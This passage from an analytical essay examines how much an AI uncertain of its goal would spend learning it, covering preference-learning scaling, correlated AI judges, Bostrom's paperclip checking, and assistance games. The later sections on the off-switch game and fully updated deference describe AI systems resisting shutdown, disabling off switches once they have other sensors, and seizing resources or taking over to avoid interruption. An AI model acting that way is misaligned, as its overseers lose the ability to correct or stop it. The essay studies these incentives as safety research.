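| 10,000 | 21 | 0.42% | 21 | 0.42% | 172 | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 41 | 0.008% | 212 | 0.04% | 6,866 | 1.4% |

How quickly error about human preferences falls depends on what one tests. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from an internet forum to predict which answer in each pair people had voted for. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the models' prediction error fell as a power of the amount of data, as in the formula. On questions with objectively correct answers, the larger models showed this pattern more often than the smaller ones. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these tests reward a style of writing, while the models became more neutral about style as they trained.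 If so, the forum votes were partly evidence about the wrong thing, and no number of them would have been enough. Prediction error also differs from lost utility, so these results don't give a value of $a$ that an assessor could put into the formula.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes an even slower case. An agent uses $M$ pairwise comparisons to choose from a huge pool of answers whose values follow a normal distribution. Those comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average. The gain from learning therefore grows only as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The paper proves this for its model, and the formula also closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large AI model stood in for the people whose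 preferences mattered.

If the gain is $S\sqrt{2\ln M}$, the best number of comparisons, $M$, satisfies $M\sqrt{2\ln M} = S/c$. Raising $S/c$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases the best $M$ from about 2,500 to 202,000, a factor of about 80. Some of this demand comes from wanting to look at more answers, as an agent that knew its goal might too.

### Is there a minimum amount of information?

A theorem that set a minimum on the information an agent needs about its goal would let an assessor skip the estimate of $a$. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove one for a related problem. Designers give an agent a fixed approximation $\hat r$ of the true reward function $r^*$, and the agent then maximises the approximation. For the result to reach a safety threshold $V$, the approximation must contain at least this much information about the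 true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\,D(V\,\|\,v)$$

Here $v$ is roughly the true reward that the agent would produce by maximising an unrelated goal. $D$ measures how far apart the probabilities $V$ and $v$ are. The number $q$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it chose. A small $q$ raises the minimum because the agent can't rely on reaching any particular safe outcome, so it needs a long list of alternatives.

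For example, if $V$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $q$ is one in a million, the approximation needs at least 2.3 million bits. A reading that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits, so this would take more than 8 million readings. If $q$ is 1, the minimum falls to 2.3 bits. The minimum therefore depends mostly on $q$, which is very hard to estimate for a real agent.

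The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes with equal rewards, and argue that this kind of generalisation wouldn't help much. They assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If an agent could nearly always reach some member of a large group of safe outcomes, $q$ for that group would be close to 1 and the minimum would be small.

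Even where the assumptions hold, the bound doesn't show how spending on information grows with the stakes. It leaves out the resources needed to get information, and it measures rewards on a fixed scale from −1 to 1, so larger stakes don't affect it. It also applies to an agent that treats its approximation as final. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent would need less information at the start if it kept learning and could ask about outcomes it was unsure of.

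### Spending grows, but its share shrinks

When error falls as $n^{-a}$, the agent's spending $cn$ is proportional to $S^{1/(1+a)}$. This grows without limit, but more slowly than $S$ for every positive $a$. As a share of the stakes, it is proportional to

$$S^{-a/(1+a)}$$

which shrinks to zero. With $a = 0.25$ the decline is slow, and a hundredfold increase in the stakes still leaves the share at 40% of what it was.

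The shrinking share doesn't depend on this formula. If enough readings can bring the expected error as close to zero as the agent likes, some fixed number of them brings the expected loss from error below 1% of the stakes. Once the stakes are large enough, those readings use up less than 1% of the stakes too. The total loss, including the readings, is then below 2%, so an agent following the best plan can't spend more than 2% on readings. The same argument works for any percentage.

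It does rely on a price that stays fixed as the stakes grow, but the price of delay grows with them. If the estate shrinks by 3% with each reading, waiting for one reading loses 3 units of an estate of 100 and 30,000 units of an estate of 1,000,000. The ratio $S/c$ is the same for both, so the executor takes three readings in either case and loses the same share of the estate.

### Readings that share their errors

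The uncle's friends may have heard the same rumour, in which case agreement between them proves less than it seems to. If every pair of readings has errors with correlation $r$, the variance of the average of $n$ readings is

$$\sigma^2 r + \frac{\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}$$

More readings reduce only the second part. The best number of readings for estimating the unknown weight becomes $\sigma\sqrt{S(1-r)/c}$, which still grows as the square root of the stakes. But the first part leaves a loss of $S\sigma^2 r$, which grows in proportion to the stakes.

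*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the same point about decisions in general. As an agent adds dependent sources, the value of their information may level off well below the value of perfect information.

Consulting more AI judges can add little information when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In the main test, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not have raised that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would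 have been right 99.99% of the time.

With a correlation of 0.39 and stakes of 1,000,000, the executor would spend about 330 units consulting roughly 166 friends about the unknown weight. It would still expect to lose about 35,000 units because of the error the friends share. It would gain much more from a source with different errors than from more friends.

Different sources don't always have different errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between three leading models from different companies, which made them worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones doubled the group's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the three leading models' majority vote was still more accurate than the mixed group's, 93% against 92%, because each leading model was much more accurate than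 the weaker ones. An assessor therefore needs to know both how accurate an agent's new sensors would be and whether they would repeat its existing mistakes.

### When enlargement makes readings cheaper

An agent can also enlarge itself to lower the price of each reading. Suppose new equipment cuts the price from 2 to 0.5. The executor would give up at most the amount by which the equipment reduces its total loss from readings and errors.

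| Stakes | Short list | Unknown weight | Detailed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | 42 | 418 |
| 1,000,000 | 65 | 424 | 16,600 |

After buying the equipment, the executor takes more readings but spends less on them in total. With the unknown weight, for example, it takes twice as many readings, each at a quarter of the price.

The price of each reading may also fall steadily as the agent grows. Hu and Zhuang mention that items bought in bulk often cost less per unit. Suppose the total price of $n$ readings is proportional to $n^b$, with $b$ below 1. Spending is then proportional to $S^{b/(a+b)}$, so its share of the stakes still shrinks toward zero as the stakes grow. But the number of readings can grow faster than the stakes. If $a$ is 0.25 and $b$ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the stakes leads to 464 times as many readings but only 22 times as much spending.

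The three kinds of goal differ most when the outlay is large and fixed. If the equipment in the table cost 1,000, the executor would buy it for the detailed goal once the stakes passed about 30,000, and for the unknown weight once they passed about 5.6 million. For the short list, the stakes would have to be more than $10^{60}$ times 1,000,000.

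## Check whether the agent ever stops

The value of perfect information limits how much an agent can gain by learning its goal, but not how much the agent will consume while learning. An agent stops when one more reading would lose it more utility than it expects to gain.

If every reading lowers utility by at least some fixed amount, the limit on the gain also limits the number of readings worth taking. In the running example, no plan can gain more than 40 over acting at once. If the executor loses 2 units of utility per reading, any plan that averages more than 20 readings is therefore no better than acting at once. If readings don't lower utility, the number worth taking has no limit. The executor's expected utility keeps rising towards 100 without reaching it, so there is always a little more to gain.

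### The paperclip counter

The best-known example of an agent that doesn't stop is an AI in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* whose goal is to make a million paperclips. According to an article published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, Bostrom argues that a sensible agent would never assign zero probability to having failed, because its perception is fallible. So after apparently making a million, it would keep making paperclips, or build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have gone wrong.

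Bostrom had already made the argument in 2012 about an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. The agent could keep acquiring resources to test again and again whether it had really made 32. Bostrom's conditions were that the agent has nothing better to do and that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside.

The argument depends on that condition. The goal is saturated, meaning that once the paperclips exist, more resources can only make success more certain. The agent has no other use for its resources, so it gives up nothing by using them to check.

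Suppose instead that each check has a price. The agent starts with an even chance of having failed, and each check halves that chance because the agent repairs any mistake it finds. As a share of the goal's value, check number $k$ then adds

$$2^{-(k+1)}$$

If each check uses up a millionth of the goal's value, the 18th is worthwhile because it adds about 1.9 millionths. The 19th would add only 0.95 millionths, so the agent stops after 18. Even if each check used up only one part in $10^{30}$, the agent would stop after 98.

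These amounts are measured in utility, not in matter or energy. An agent that cares only about its paperclips could take a galaxy apart to make a single check without giving up anything it values.

Each check could also use up a smaller share of the goal's value than the last. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could colonise much of the observable universe after spending resources only once, to launch a single self-reproducing probe. The agent might then go on improving its calculations and defences indefinitely, despite steeply diminishing returns. In the example, if the first check uses up a millionth of the goal's value and each later check uses up half as much as the one before, the agent never stops, although all its checks together use up only two millionths.

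The assumption that every check halves the chance of failure is optimistic. The agent's memory might have a fault that makes it misread every count, and counting again with the same equipment can't reduce its doubt below the chance of that fault. An agent with nothing more valuable to do would then have a reason to build different equipment.

### When resources have another use

The executor's candidate goals are not saturated, so any unit it spends on readings is one that the library or the chapel could have used. It therefore stops after 41 readings, even with a million units at stake.

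The resources used by a check have some expected value to the agent if even one of its candidate goals can always use more. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 that its goal is to make ten paperclips, which would give it a utility of 100 and use almost none of its stock. It has credence 0.01 that its goal is to fill libraries with books, which would give it a utility of 100 if it spent all its stock on books and proportionally less otherwise. A check that uses a thousandth of the stock therefore gives up 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 in expected utility. The agent stops after 15 checks, having used 1.5% of its stock, and spends the rest on books.

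This agent has stopped checking, but it would still like more resources to buy more books. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many goals is insatiable if even one of those goals is insatiable. People want only so much oxygen, for example, but their wish to improve the world has no such limit. The page adds that a single goal the AI can never be certain of having achieved would also be enough to make it want the universe's resources. This second claim is weaker for an AI with many goals. If another of its goals can always use more resources, checking takes resources away from that goal, so the AI soon stops. It may still try to take everything, but it will use very little of what it takes for checking.

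Having plenty of resources can also remove the motive to learn. Suppose the library and the chapel each need only a new roof, at 100 units, and the executor has 1,000. If the uncle wouldn't have minded a gift to the other building, the executor can pay for both roofs. That act is best under both candidate goals, so the value of perfect information is zero. The executor might keep inspecting the roofs indefinitely, but it has no reason to consult the notary's register. It would still need to learn its goal if the two candidates conflicted, for example if the uncle might have wanted the chapel to fall down.

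### Doubt about success and doubt about meaning

Bostrom's paperclip argument applies only in part to an agent that is uncertain about its goal. Bostrom's agent knows what a paperclip is and doubts only whether it has made enough of them, while an agent with an uncertain goal doubts what it is supposed to make. If no evidence is conclusive, neither agent ever becomes certain, and free evidence can remain useful to both.

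The paperclip agent can make its paperclips first and check them afterwards, because it can replace any that are missing, but an executor that can't take back a grant has to do all its learning beforehand. If readings use up nothing and the stock never shrinks, any plan to take a fixed number of readings can be improved by adding more. But an executor that always takes one more never makes a grant and achieves nothing, so no plan is best. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, discuss a similar problem, the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which it is always better to use resources later. The executor avoids this problem if delay leaves it even slightly worse off.

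Evidence can also run out. The executor may have nothing left to consult that would help it decide between its candidate goals, whereas an agent counting paperclips can usually find some new way to count them.

Doubt about what its goal means can also make an agent consume less. An agent unsure what its designers meant by "make ten paperclips" may give some credence to goals under which turning the planet into computers is a disaster. Suppose its credence in such goals is only one in a million, and the disaster is as bad as ten paperclips are good. Taking the planet then carries an expected loss of a millionth of the value of ten paperclips. Nineteen ordinary checks bring the chance of failure below one in a million, and after that, nothing the agent could learn by taking the planet would be worth the expected loss.

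### Objections to the case

Gallow gives the example of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. This is a good objection to growth before the delivery. Afterwards, growth no longer delays the milk, and the agent could start gathering resources to make sure that it really delivered milk. A fixed deadline would remove this reason to grow. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can affect its success, so further checks are worthless. But a distant deadline would leave the agent plenty of time to grow.

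Gallow also rejects the reply that growth would cost a superintelligence little. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that its costs are low means assuming something about its desires. The paperclip case includes this assumption, because the agent is stipulated to want nothing but paperclips.

Thorstad argues that an agent would have to be extremely misaligned to disempower humanity. It would have to give that harm far too little weight, or value its other goals so much that they outweighed it. Checking endlessly would require even more extreme misalignment, because when the next check adds only a trillionth of the goal's value, even a tiny concern for the people in the way would stop the agent.

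Thorstad doubts that capable systems would be so single-minded. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. Bostrom replies to such objections that an AI may fully understand what people meant but care about it only as a means to its own goal. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do if it could act.

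Designers could tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom replies that there is no guarantee it would reach 95% in a way people would expect. The forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* adds that an agent content with "good enough" may rewrite itself into one that isn't. A commenter illustrates this with Sally, who is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips. She is about to toss a coin. If she loses, she gets eight, and if she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. She knows she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. If she turns herself into a maximiser, she would hold out for the ten, so she can expect nine.

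Another commenter objected that Sally would have no such temptation if her utility levelled off at nine paperclips, because she wouldn't care about the tenth. This is right, but she would then be a maximiser with bounded utility, and the post expects that kind of agent to count its paperclips obsessively. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target doesn't help either because, as one participant pointed out, it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no new information could lower its expected utility.

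Other proposals limit consumption directly. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, participants suggested capping the agent's energy, its computing cycles and the area it may touch. These caps would work however uncertain the agent was, but designers would need a way to count everything it controlled. Another suggestion was to tell the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, leaving the world as it was. Someone replied that if this restriction began only after the paperclips were finished, the agent might take over the planet first so that nobody could interrupt it.

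### Goals with unlimited stakes

If utilities have no upper limit, the value of perfect information can be infinite. Suppose an agent has an endless list of candidate goals, with credence 1/2 in goal 1, 1/4 in goal 2, 1/8 in goal 3 and so on. Each goal has one act that serves it and no other goal. That act is worth 2 if goal 1 is true, 4 for goal 2, 8 for goal 3, and so on. Every act has an expected utility of 1 today, so the value of perfect information is

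$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \times 2^{i} \;-\; 1 \;=\; \infty$$

The agent would give up 99% of its stock for the answer, because the expected utility of the remaining 1% would still be infinite.

The agent wouldn't necessarily search forever. Suppose it can ask whether goal 1 is true, then goal 2, and so on, and always gets a conclusive answer. Each question doubles the expected utility of its best act, so it would keep asking until it got a "yes", even if each question used up 40% of its remaining stock. But each answer is "yes" half the time, so the search takes only two questions on average.

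Infinite values also prevent the agent from comparing plans. Learning the goal with the whole stock left and learning it with 1% left both have infinite expected utility, so the calculation gives the agent no reason to save the other 99%. If the agent caps its utilities at $2^{20}$ (about a million), the value of perfect information falls from infinity to 20. Many goals have a cap anyway. If utility is proportional to resources, for example, it can't exceed what the reachable universe would yield.

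### Finer and finer questions

A larger agent may think of questions about its goal that never occurred to the smaller one. The executor might distinguish the library's roof from its shelves, and then one kind of slate from another. London and Mohseni's theorem gives each such refinement a positive expected value before subtracting the resources it uses, but infinitely many positive gains can have a finite sum. If the first refinement adds 10 and each later one adds half as much as the last, the total never reaches 20. If each refinement uses resources worth 1, the executor stops after four, because the fifth would add only 0.625.

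An agent can stop refining even when the possible gains have an infinite sum. Suppose refinement number $k$ adds $10/k$. The total then grows without limit, but the eleventh refinement adds only 0.91, so an executor that gives up 1 for each refinement stops after ten.

The executor decides whether to continue by comparing the expected gain from the next refinement with the resources that refinement would use. If utility has an upper limit, the expected gains must eventually shrink towards zero, so the executor can go on for ever only if the resources used per refinement shrink too. Suppose the gains halve each time as before, while the first refinement uses 1 unit and each later one uses a third as much as the one before it. The executor then never stops, but all its refinements together use only 1.5 units, so an agent can go on learning for ever and consume very little.

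The gains may not shrink smoothly. An agent that wants to make diamonds may settle a series of trivial questions about crystals and then discover that atoms have nuclei, which raises a much bigger question about its goal. Nobody assessing an agent can list the questions a larger version of it would think of. Several small gains in a row are therefore only weak evidence that the next one will be small.

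### Goals that the agent cannot compute

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose the uncle left his money to the library if a certain program ever stops, and to the chapel if it doesn't. The executor can run the program and give the money to the library if it stops. But if it runs for ever, the executor may never be certain that the money should go to the chapel.

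The executor can still do well without certainty. Suppose it starts with credence 0.6 that the program will stop, and each day of running uses up half the remaining chance. If each day also lowers utility by 1, the executor should run the program for up to seven days, then fund the chapel if it hasn't stopped. This plan has less than a half-percent chance of funding the wrong building. The chance of learning something falls each day while the loss of utility stays the same, so the executor stops running the program just as it would if the question had a computable answer.

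The executor may have no good basis for assuming the halving. A program can run for an enormously long time before stopping, and no general formula gives a time after which it is safe to conclude that it never will. If the executor overestimates the chance that the program will stop soon, it may keep running it far too long.

### Physical limits

Physics limits how much any agent can compute, but the limits are extremely high. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) shows that a computer's energy limits its speed and its entropy limits its memory. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could perform at most about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total. The speed limit doesn't give an agent a reason to stop growing, because it rises in proportion to energy, and the agent can raise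 it by acquiring more matter.

Erasing information imposes a different limit. An irreversible change to one bit, such as resetting it to zero, releases at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space today, a kilogram converted entirely to energy would pay for about $3 \times 10^{39}$ erasures. If every operation erased a bit, a computer running at Lloyd's maximum speed would use that up in about six trillionths of a second.

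Reversible computations avoid this loss in principle because they erase nothing, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that an agent still has to erase bits to prepare fresh memory and correct errors. They conclude that an agent with finite resources can perform only a finite number of irreversible computations. Even the paperclip agent must eventually run out of resources for checking, though perhaps only after using everything within reach.

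Sandberg and colleagues also argue that waiting would allow far more computation with those resources. The universe is cooling, and each erasure takes less energy at a lower temperature. The temperature will level off after about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule would be enough for about $10^{30}$ times as many erasures as it is now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore spread out early to secure resources and then lie dormant. They suggest that this could explain why we see no aliens.

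This would give an agent unsure of its goal a reason to acquire resources now and do most of its thinking later. Sandberg and colleagues mention that a civilisation may be uncertain about its ultimate values even when it has convincing reasons for them. If it has to fix its colonisation plans early and can't renegotiate them, it may want to leave room for other values.

In *Comment on 'The Aestivation Hypothesis for Resolving Fermi's Paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, Jess Riedel and Robin Hanson reply that there is no need to wait. The proposal assumes that a computer can shed the entropy it produces only by passing it to the cosmic background. But the universe today contains vast systems that are far from maximum entropy, and a computer can pass its entropy to them instead. Each bit of their spare capacity lets it erase one bit, at any temperature. The original paper had acknowledged that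 erasure could draw on resources other than energy, such as an ordered collection of spinning particles, but it said that making one would presumably take work unless the civilisation found one untapped. If Bennett and colleagues are right, waiting won't let an agent make $10^{30}$ times as many readings from the same resources, and the number of erasures it can make is still finite.

A very large agent also has to wait for its own signals. If part of it is 10 million light years away, a question to that part and its answer take at least 20 million years. By the figures given earlier for the loss of galaxies and the burning of stars, that delay would lose the agent a little over half a percent of everything it could ever reach. The agent can gather many independent readings at once and combine them after a single delay, but extra size doesn't help with a calculation in which each step depends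 on the one before.

Eventually, the expansion of space cuts off distant parts of the agent from one another, after which they can't share any later conclusions about the goal. For all of them to reach the same conclusion, the agent must finish learning before they lose contact.

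## Assess an AI built to learn human preferences

Some researchers propose deliberately building AI systems that are unsure of their goal. The goal is to do what people want, and the AI has to learn what that is. Unlike the executor, whose uncle is dead, the AI can ask the people concerned, so its uncertainty may not give it a strong motive to acquire sensors and compute.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this design a precise form, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot uses what it learns about the human's tastes to help them, without adopting those tastes as its own. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee.

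### How much one human choice can reveal

In the paper's example, a robot helps someone make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to this person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, while making 90 of one item is worth only 45 on average. If the robot knew $\theta$, it would get 67.8 on average, so perfect information is worth 17.8.

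Before acting, the robot watches the person make two items. Someone who simply makes what they like best will make two paperclips if $\theta$ is above a half and two staples if it is below. The robot then makes 90 of the same item and gets 67.5 on average. After seeing this one choice, it could gain at most another 0.3 from any amount of equipment.

The person can do even better by teaching. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples, but if they make two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making one of each is part of the best joint strategy. The human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, although nobody programmed either to do so.

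Real preferences are much harder to convey than a single number, and people make mistakes. But the example shows why an assessor should first work out what the AI could learn by watching or asking people, and then count only what equipment would add.

### Why the AI lets people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. Suppose an AI has a plan worth 100 if people want it and −50 if they don't, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to their wanting it. Carrying out the plan immediately is worth 40 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI announces the plan and waits, a person who knows what they want will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 60 on average, 20 more than acting immediately.

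In general, if $U$ is the utility of the plan, the gain from waiting is

$$\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

This is never negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts. It is zero if the AI is already sure whether the plan is good.

The formula assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If they decide wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 52, which is still better than acting. If they are wrong more than a quarter of the time, the AI does better by acting without them. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

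Human error also gives the AI a reason to want another source of information. Suppose a sensor could tell it whether the plan is good and would be wrong only 2% of the time. Relying on the sensor is worth 58.4, so the AI would give up as much as 6.4 to get it. Once it had the sensor, it would follow the reading even if a person who is wrong 10% of the time disagreed, so the person's decision would be worth nothing to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

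The AI may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. The AI knows whether the code was written for the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but only the user knows which version is running. Old code is worth 3 if run on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 if run on the new system and −5 on the old one. All four combinations are equally likely.

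If the AI always waits for permission, the AI and the user can average at most 1. If it runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, they get 1.75. A sensor that showed the AI the version number would raise this to 2, and the AI would never need to wait. Asking the user "Which version do you have?" would add the same 0.25, but an AI with the sensor no longer depends on the user to answer.

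Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes can do as well as possible without ever deferring to the human. But they also found cases in which giving the AI less information, or the human more, makes the AI defer less, so withholding information from the AI isn't a reliable way to make it defer.

### Fully updated deference

If an AI defers to people because they know something it doesn't, it may stop deferring once it has learned what they know. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates this with an AI that starts with credence 1/3 in each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$. It begins to pursue mostly $U_1$, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ must be wrong and raises its credence in each of the others to 1/2.

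Arbital leaves the utilities of the outcomes as symbols. The table assumes that the AI can produce an outcome worth 100 under whichever goal it pursues and 0 under the others. An even mixture of $U_2$ and $U_3$ yields 50 under either. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue their own goal $V$, and the AI expects the result to be worth 60 by its own true goal.

| Policy | Expected utility to the AI |
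|---|---|
| Continue with $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$ | 50 |
| Switch to $U_3$ | 50 |
| Pursue the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 50 |
| Shut down and leave things to people | 60 |
| Stay on, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 100, minus the price of learning |

Among the first five policies, the AI chooses to shut down. It does so even though people are less capable than it is, because they would aim at the right target while it would be guessing. In general, it prefers shutdown to pursuing the average if

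$$\tfrac12 U_2(u_\Delta) + \tfrac12 U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

Here $u_\Delta$ is the outcome of pursuing the average, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the outcomes people would produce if $U_2$ or $U_3$, respectively, were right. A longer list of dissimilar goals makes this condition easier to satisfy, because the AI's best guess gets worse while people's knowledge stays as good.

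The last policy in the table changes the result. The AI now refuses to shut down if learning its goal would use up less than 40. A longer list of goals doesn't help unless it makes learning use up much more.

An AI can refuse to shut down without enlarging itself. Suppose it could settle the matter by staying on and asking one question, which would lower its payoff from 100 to 98. Extra equipment could then add at most 2. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, learns without any new sensors that it is red, and has no further use for people. If people refuse to answer an AI that is resisting them, however, answers become harder to get and equipment becomes more attractive.

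Arbital explains that if designers kept the AI from ever learning which goal is right, they would also remove its reason to defer to people. The AI defers because it believes people act differently depending on which goal is right, so it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believes instead that nothing could settle the question, it will pursue the average of the possible goals, with no motive to grow in order to learn.

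### Is the problem the AI's list of goals?

Arbital's argument matters most if the AI ends up with a goal far from $V$. Stuart Russell, replying to the blog post, objected that the paperclip example works only because the AI gives zero credence to every goal that people actually have. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with zero credence stays at zero whatever the AI observes, so enlarging itself could not correct this mistake. But evidence can raise even a very small credence. If a goal starts at odds of one in a million, and each reading is right 80% of the time, ten more readings for it than against it bring the odds to about even.

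Ivan Vendrov has made a similar reply to Arbital. Suppose $V$ is on the AI's list, and the AI resists shutdown because it believes it can serve people better by staying on. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad by people's own standard. If it is wrong, it has made an error that a more capable AI should be less likely to make. Vendrov concludes that the real difficulties are choosing a list that includes the true goal, and building AI systems that form accurate beliefs when competition may favour systems that are merely effective. One objection is that the AI's rule for interpreting evidence partly determines what it counts as an error, so an AI with a faulty rule can reason perfectly and still end up with the wrong goal.

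Christiano agrees that the dispute is about misspecified starting credences and whether evidence can identify what people want. But he thinks this makes Arbital's argument a good one. Many researchers want an AI that accepts correction because they doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that would reach the right answer, even with unlimited data. An AI that is uncertain about its goal still needs such a procedure. The uncertainty could still be useful for a while if the AI is far from having learned all it can.

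Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection. He doubts instead that anyone could give a superintelligent AI suitable credences, including the truth and a sound way of learning from observations. If someone solved those problems, Shah would be content for the AI to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down.

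These replies lead to very different views of self-enlargement. If the AI's list includes the true goal and its evidence can identify that goal, growing to learn may be what people would want. Arbital accepts that designers could then let the AI improve itself as fast as it liked. If the list or the rule for interpreting evidence is wrong, more compute and sensors bring the AI to the wrong goal sooner and make it harder to stop.

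Russell also argued that a small error might be acceptable. If pursuing a slightly wrong goal gave people 99.9% of what the right one would, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI. This is true when the error has such a small effect, but a small error in the description of a goal can have enormous effects. If an AI knew a thousand things people need but left out oxygen, its list would be 99.9% complete, and following it could still kill everyone.

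Yudkowsky replied that the AI can foresee that more evidence will eventually not be worth gathering, and can protect itself now. It only needs to know that it will then be able to serve its goal better than people would, whichever goal it settles on.

Russell answered that in the off-switch game, "keep observing" is itself a plan, and the AI should ask before carrying it out unless it is sure that people would allow it. Observing may be harmless, but using scarce resources or blocking a railway line to do it is not. An AI unsure whether people would allow this would ask before building a data centre to study their wishes. The protection this gives depends on the AI's candidate goals. If all of them are about paperclips and staples, the AI cannot learn from a refusal what harm people have in mind.

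### What recent work changes

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small numbers of goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The AI could see the blocks but not the plan of the house, so it had to infer the plan from what its partner did.

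A simulated human working alone completed 71% of the house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the AI's help, it completed 80% and placed or broke 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with the AI's help. When a player removed a block from a wall that the AI had built too high, the AI worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself.

An AI therefore doesn't necessarily need a huge amount of evidence to choose among a huge number of candidate goals. This one had trained on other houses, so it could infer a lot from a few blocks. Extra computation while it was helping made no clear difference. When the AI's look-ahead search was switched off, the simulated human still needed 158 actions. But computation during training was essential, and so was an accurate model of how people build.

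How an AI interprets an action can matter more than how well it sees the action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot who each have one block left to place. The goal is either to put both blocks on the side or to put one on the side and one on top. The person goes first and places a block on the side, which is sensible under either goal.

A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone updates only a little. If its credence that both blocks belong on the side was $b$, it becomes at most

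$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If the robot's credence in the right goal starts at 0.3, the person's move raises it only to 0.46, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the robot starts with more than 2/3 credence in the wrong goal, no move by the person will get them the shape they want. A better camera wouldn't help, because the robot already saw the move clearly.

A robot that treats the move as a signal reasons that someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there to make that clear, so it becomes certain that both blocks belong on the side. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in a class of games like this one, a single action can reveal the goal without the person sacrificing anything. The method needs about as much computation as planning with a known goal. But it can go wrong if the person wasn't trying to signal. Someone who wanted a block on top but carelessly started with the side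 would get the wrong shape.

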